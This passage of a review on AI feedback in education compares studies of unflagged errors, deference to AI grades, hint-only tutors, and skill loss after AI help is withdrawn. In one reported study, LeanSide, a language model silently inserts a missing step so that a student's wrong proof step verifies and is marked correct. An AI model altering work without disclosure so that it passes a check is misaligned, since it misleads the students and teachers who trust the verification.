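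The assistants also changed 11.3% of the AI's judgements. Some of these changes must have caught errors that the AI had missed, and others must have removed false alarms, but the researchers don't report how many there were of each. The assistants found that the AI was usually too strict, and several preferred it that way. One explained, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." An assistant who skips over a problem because the AI passed it has made an omission error, and the student gets no feedback on that problem from either the AI or the assistant.

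The higher essay scores don't show whether this happened, because the researchers scored the drafts with the same AI process that had suggested the comments. If GPT-4o missed a mistake in the first draft, it would probably miss it in the final one too, and the student would lose no marks for leaving it in. An expert who marked 60 of the essays agreed with the AI on 84.6% of rubric items, which is reasonable support for the scores in general but doesn't separate errors the AI had flagged from those it had missed.

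People working without AI also miss errors. Several assistants who had commented without the AI noticed mistakes in the final drafts that they had overlooked in the first drafts, and assistants who used it said it caught things they would have missed. The trial shows that AI suggestions helped the assistants, but not how much the assistants improved the AI's feedback, because no group of students received the AI's comments without a human check.

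Teachers may also defer to AI. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos in which 1,300 teachers reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong grade. The researchers told them the grade came from either AI or another teacher. When the grade was too harsh, the gap the researchers used to measure unfair grading was 22% larger with the AI label. Teachers who felt confident with technology were among the least likely to challenge the AI-labeled grade.

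When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Lenient grades are the closer match to unflagged errors, since both give a student credit for work that doesn't deserve it. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that teachers overlook more of these mistakes when AI makes them. Teachers could still be missing them, and missing just as many when they think a colleague made them.

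### Comments from other students

Other students can serve as a second checker. Zhu, Wang and Searsmith (2025), in *Writing With Machines and Peers*, followed ten graduate students who wrote 3,500-word reviews over eight weeks. An AI reviewer commented on their first drafts, and the students revised them before exchanging comments with classmates. They relied on the AI for surface edits and meeting the rubric, and on their classmates for developing ideas and connecting them to their field.

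This division of labour is promising because classmates may notice problems that depend on knowing the field, which language models can overlook. But the order of the comments could explain part of the pattern, since the AI had dealt with many surface problems before the classmates read the drafts. The study also had no independent list of the errors in each draft. Teachers who want classmates to search independently should probably hide the AI's comments from them, since they might otherwise check only the parts the AI commented on.

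### Restating the student's work

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence that students can find an error the AI has marked as correct. The paper describes a system that helps students write mathematical proofs. A student writes in ordinary language, and a language model translates each step into Lean, a formal language for proofs that a computer can check. The system then translates the Lean version back into ordinary mathematics and shows it beside the student's own. Verified steps get a green mark.

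Sometimes the translation was unfaithful. If a student left out a transpose (an operation that swaps a matrix's rows and columns), the formal version might not run, so the model added it without telling the student. Lean then verified the repaired step, and the student's wrong step got a green mark. The student could still find the error by noticing that the system's version differed from hers. This happened in 11 of the 87 rounds of revision that the researchers analysed.

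In three cases, students failed to notice that a restatement didn't match what they meant, usually because the step had a green mark and they were busy with steps that had error messages. To make students check the restatements, the designers required them to click "this is what I meant" or "not what I meant" for every step before handing in their proof. Most students left this until the end, when all the error messages were gone.

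The study had only 23 participants, many of them studying computer science or mathematics. It had no group without restatements, so some of the students who found their slips this way might have found them anyway by rereading. Restatements also don't help with misconceptions, because a faithful restatement of a false belief will match what the student believes.

Still, the idea could carry over to programs. A plain description of the chickenpox code would list what it does, including "rounds the answer to five decimal places". The student could compare that line with the assignment herself, so the model wouldn't need to identify the rounding as a mistake. But she would have to check that the description was complete, because a model that left the rounding out of its hint might also leave it out of the description.

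### Students who switch the restrictions off

Remedies that make students work harder are of little use if students avoid them. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, gave students in a large introductory programming course an AI assistant that explained ideas but wouldn't write code. Students could remove this restriction by pressing a "See Solution" button. Of the 885 students who tried the three problems, 50% pressed it at least once and 14% used it for all three.

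Students who used the button for every problem averaged 66 in supervised exams, compared with 72 or 73 for the rest. Struggling students had more reason to press it, so this doesn't mean that the button lowered their marks. Students in the bottom quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to use it for every problem. Students said they used it because they needed help, ran out of time, lacked self-control or were curious. The instructors had told them they were welcome to use it, so some were probably just trying a new feature.

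A full solution isn't necessarily worse than a hint for finding unflagged errors. It contains the correct version of every line, including those a hint would have skipped, so a student who compared it carefully with her own work could find all her errors. But she could also copy it without comparing the two, or compare them carelessly, as some students in the hint-writing experiment may have done.

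Making the restrictions compulsory wouldn't solve the problem, because students can open another chatbot. That is partly why Kapoor and colleagues built the button, since teachers can at least see what happens inside their own tool. A two-minute checking task may therefore achieve more than a thorough one that half the class avoids.

### Matching remedies to causes

The right remedy depends on why the error went unflagged and why the student didn't look for it. The last column covers only the studies described in this section.

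| Cause | Remedy that could help | Evidence on unflagged errors |
|---|---|---|
| The AI didn't detect the error | A restatement of the student's work, or a second checker who hasn't seen the AI's comments | Some for restatements, from Guo and colleagues; no separate count for second checkers |
| The AI didn't know the assignment's rules | Giving it the rules, or a note on what it didn't check | None |
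| A filter held back a doubtful comment | A mark on the place without an explanation | None |
| The AI named only the main problem | The number of errors that remain | None |
| The student took the lack of a comment as approval | Reasons for the parts without comments, or exercises with planted omissions | None; Tao and colleagues tested reasons only for suggestions the AI had made |
| The student believed fluent but wrong advice | Shorter replies, expressions of doubt, or written reasons | None; these remedies reduce commission errors |
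| The student knew too little to find the error | Practice in correcting errors with a tutor | None; Asher and colleagues gave their tutor the answers |

The best-tested remedies address bad advice, where a researcher can plant a false statement and count how many students accept it. These remedies may not help students find errors the AI did not flag, because a student who becomes good at judging AI comments may spend all her effort on the comments. Asking students to give written reasons for their judgments is still worthwhile, since AI feedback also contains false alarms, but the task has to include the parts of the work that received no comment.

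Some remedies require nothing from the student. Giving the model the assignment sheet takes little effort and may well help, though GPT-4 was given the rule against rounding and still left the mistake out of its hint. A teacher who wants a correct program can add tests, a second model or a human reviewer. But if she wants students to be able to find the error themselves, she has to leave some of the searching to them.

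## Whether students can find errors once the help is removed

A student who misses the rounding mistake while reading a hint may still find a similar mistake next week without a hint, or she may never have learned how to look for mistakes. Only a test without the AI can show which. Her work with AI help is a poor guide, since people in the logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, did better while they could ask for help than alone afterwards.

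The result of such a test also depends on what researchers compare the students' performance with. Suppose a class finds 30% of errors before it gets AI feedback, 60% while it has the feedback and 40% after the teacher removes it. The class looks dependent because it does 20 points worse than it did with the feedback, but it still does 10 points better than it did at the start. If similar students who practised without AI now find 50%, the feedback held the class back.

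### Prompts about students' own reviews

*Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test of whether students come to depend on AI prompts about their own feedback. In the study, 1,625 students in 10 courses reviewed each other's work for eight weeks. During the first four weeks, software prompted them to improve any review that was too general or not detailed enough. It checked, for example, whether a review made concrete suggestions and whether it repeated the student's earlier comments.

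For the other four weeks, the researchers divided the students into four groups. One group used self-monitoring checklists instead of the prompts, and another used both.

| Support in the last four weeks | Quality of the reviews |
|---|---|
| AI prompts | The benchmark |
| No prompts and no checklist | Worse |
| A checklist instead of prompts | Worse than with prompts |
| Prompts and a checklist | Not significantly better than with prompts alone |

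PsyPost's *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it* reports that without prompts, students wrote shorter reviews that were less relevant to the material and more like their own previous ones. But they didn't spend significantly less time on them, so they weren't simply rushing.

The checklist did not fully replace the AI, but accounts differ on how much it helped. Darvishi and colleagues write in their abstract that it could partly fill the gap left by the prompts, while PsyPost describes reviews written with it as about as poor as those written with no support. A teaching guide from the University of Virginia quotes the researchers calling the checklist and guidance effective compared with just removing the prompts.

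Darvishi and colleagues conclude that students tended to rely on the AI rather than learn from it. The experiment shows that students had not fully learned to do on their own what the prompts had helped them do. But every student had prompts in the first four weeks, so it can't show whether those who lost them wrote worse reviews than if they had never had any. Some measures, such as how much a review repeated earlier ones, were also close to what students were prompted to fix.

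The researchers measured the quality of the reviews, not how many errors the reviewers found. A reviewer can write a long, specific and relevant review and still overlook a wrong answer.

Removing prompts can also mislead students in a way that has little to do with skill. In the first four weeks, getting no prompt meant the software had accepted the review. After the prompts stopped, a student who hadn't noticed the change could have taken the lack of a prompt as approval.

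### Debugging and spotting fakes alone

No experiment appears to have measured how many errors students find in new work after they stop receiving AI feedback. Singh and colleagues gave students a test that included debugging after their hint-writing tasks, but too few students took it to support a conclusion. Two other experiments measured something close to error-finding, but the AI help they provided was not feedback on coursework.

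In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned to use Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had been programming for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of the programmers had access to a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, code reading and debugging.

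The programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent a lot of time writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them alone.

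This is good evidence that AI help can stop people from learning to find errors in something new. It doesn't show that they lost a skill they already had, since the library was unfamiliar to them. The effect may be smaller for feedback than for an assistant that writes code, because a student who gets a hint about her own program has written it herself and still has to correct it.

Quiz scores seem to have depended on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns that involved more thinking, such as asking for explanations, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the patterns may not have caused the difference, and the averages are rough because so few people followed each pattern.

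The other experiment tested whether people could recognise fabricated news. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 adults over four weeks at the MIT Media Lab. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

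| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with just before | +21 points |
| Alone at the end of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15 points |
| Alone at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −7 points (could be chance) |

The fall in accuracy at the end of the sessions came almost entirely from fake items, where accuracy dropped by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. It should have risen if participants had just become more willing to believe the news, so they seem to have become worse at telling real from fake.

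It is less clear that the chatbot caused this. The MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* reports that some people got worse the more they used chatbots, but nobody did the same sessions without AI, so the study can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of repeating the task. Participants may also have been tired or bored by the end of a 40-minute session. If they had lost the skill, they should have been clearly worse at the start of the next session too, before they had used the chatbot again.

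The evidence that participants didn't learn to spot fakes is stronger. An earlier study of 80 people, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), found that accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with AI and returned to 60% on new items without it. In the four-week study, 18 of the 67 participants were sceptical at first but came to believe the chatbot was teaching them.

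That chatbot also gave participants little practice in finding errors it had missed. Before the study, Rani and colleagues removed the six news items it had misjudged, so participants who accepted its judgements would nearly always have been right. Participants did somewhat better alone afterwards if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, although these questions were also associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation. The researchers examined many conversational strategies, so this link could be a coincidence.

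### Solving problems after the AI is gone

Larger experiments in mathematics and reading measured general performance, which is weak evidence about whether students can find errors. A student could learn to write better programs from AI feedback without getting better at spotting the mistakes that remain. Another might solve fewer problems alone but still check her work carefully.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults. Some participants had a GPT-5 assistant beside the problems, and it had already been given the solutions. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and all participants had three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

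| Final three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could meet that cutoff without knowing any fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took first without AI. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

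People who had used AI also did worse on the problems they attempted, so giving up doesn't explain the whole gap. In the second fractions experiment, they solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the others. In the reading experiment, the figures were about 83% and 90%.

A loss of persistence could do more damage when students search for errors than when they solve problems. Someone who skips a fraction problem knows she hasn't solved it, but a student who stops reading a program after finding two mistakes may think she has finished. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, however, and their participants had less reason to persist than students whose work counts towards a grade. The researchers also tested people immediately, so the effect may have worn off within hours.

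In the second experiment, 61% of the participants who had AI said they mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems. Those who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on the first test.

A school experiment also found that hints did less harm than answers. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand students. The Hechinger Report describes them as Turkish high-school students in grades 9 to 11. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with a GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. All students then took a test without AI.

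| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The hints prevented most or all of the harm but didn't produce a gain on the test, even though practice scores had improved so much. Students with the hint-giving version still thought they had done better on the test, and those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think it had made them learn less.

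The ordinary chatbot lowered test scores, probably for two reasons. Students often just asked it for the answer, so they got less practice. The chatbot was also right only about half the time, and according to The Hechinger Report, its method was wrong in 42% of cases. Some students may have learned a wrong method because they didn't notice the error. The hint-giving version withheld answers and also had the correct solutions, so the experiment can't show which change protected students.

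Neither result shows whether these students could find mistakes in their own mathematics. In the chess experiment, players with a help button improved less in games without it, but that doesn't show whether they could find their own mistakes either.

### Results that show improvement

Students can do better on work without AI after using it, especially if they have judged their own work first. Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, studied 1,176 first-year science students at four universities. Over three rounds, they wrote a short scientific argument, received feedback and revised it. At the end of the ten-week study, they wrote about a new topic under supervision and without AI.

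| Feedback during the course | Average score without AI (4 to 16) |
|---|---|
| Comments from classmates | 11.82 |
| AI comments | 11.46 |
| Self-evaluation, then AI comments | 12.61 |
| Self-evaluation, comments from classmates, then AI comments | 12.88 |

During the course, students who received only AI comments improved their drafts more than those who received comments from classmates. On the final task, they scored slightly lower than the classmate-feedback group, though the difference could be due to chance. Students who had evaluated their own drafts before seeing the AI comments scored 1.15 points higher than those who had gone straight to the AI.

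This is some of the best evidence for asking students to look first, because they took the test after the course and without AI. But students who evaluated their own drafts also did more work, so the benefit may not come from the order alone. The scores covered claims, evidence, reasoning, and how students handled limitations and alternative explanations. A student has to notice gaps in her argument to handle limitations and alternatives well, but the total score doesn't measure how many errors she can find.

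AI can also help students who use it to understand the material. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Those with access to an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among those who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it, but they had chosen to use it that way rather than being assigned to.

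Explaining a student's particular mistake may help less than one would expect. In the experiment on equations for fences, a questioning tutor did help, but Asher and colleagues found no evidence that AI explanations of participants' own errors helped more than generic explanations. Neither kind of explanation reliably did better than showing the correct answer.

Research on programming hints gives only limited support for lasting benefits. *It's Complicated* (2026) describes an experiment, from before language models, in which hints with explanations improved students' work on the tasks that included them. The only evidence of later benefits came from a post hoc analysis of students who also had to explain the hints to themselves, and it covered only skills they had already practised. In a more recent trial with 33 students, neither an AI tutor nor a general chatbot made a significant difference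 to learning compared with no AI, but a trial that small could easily miss a useful gain or a serious loss.
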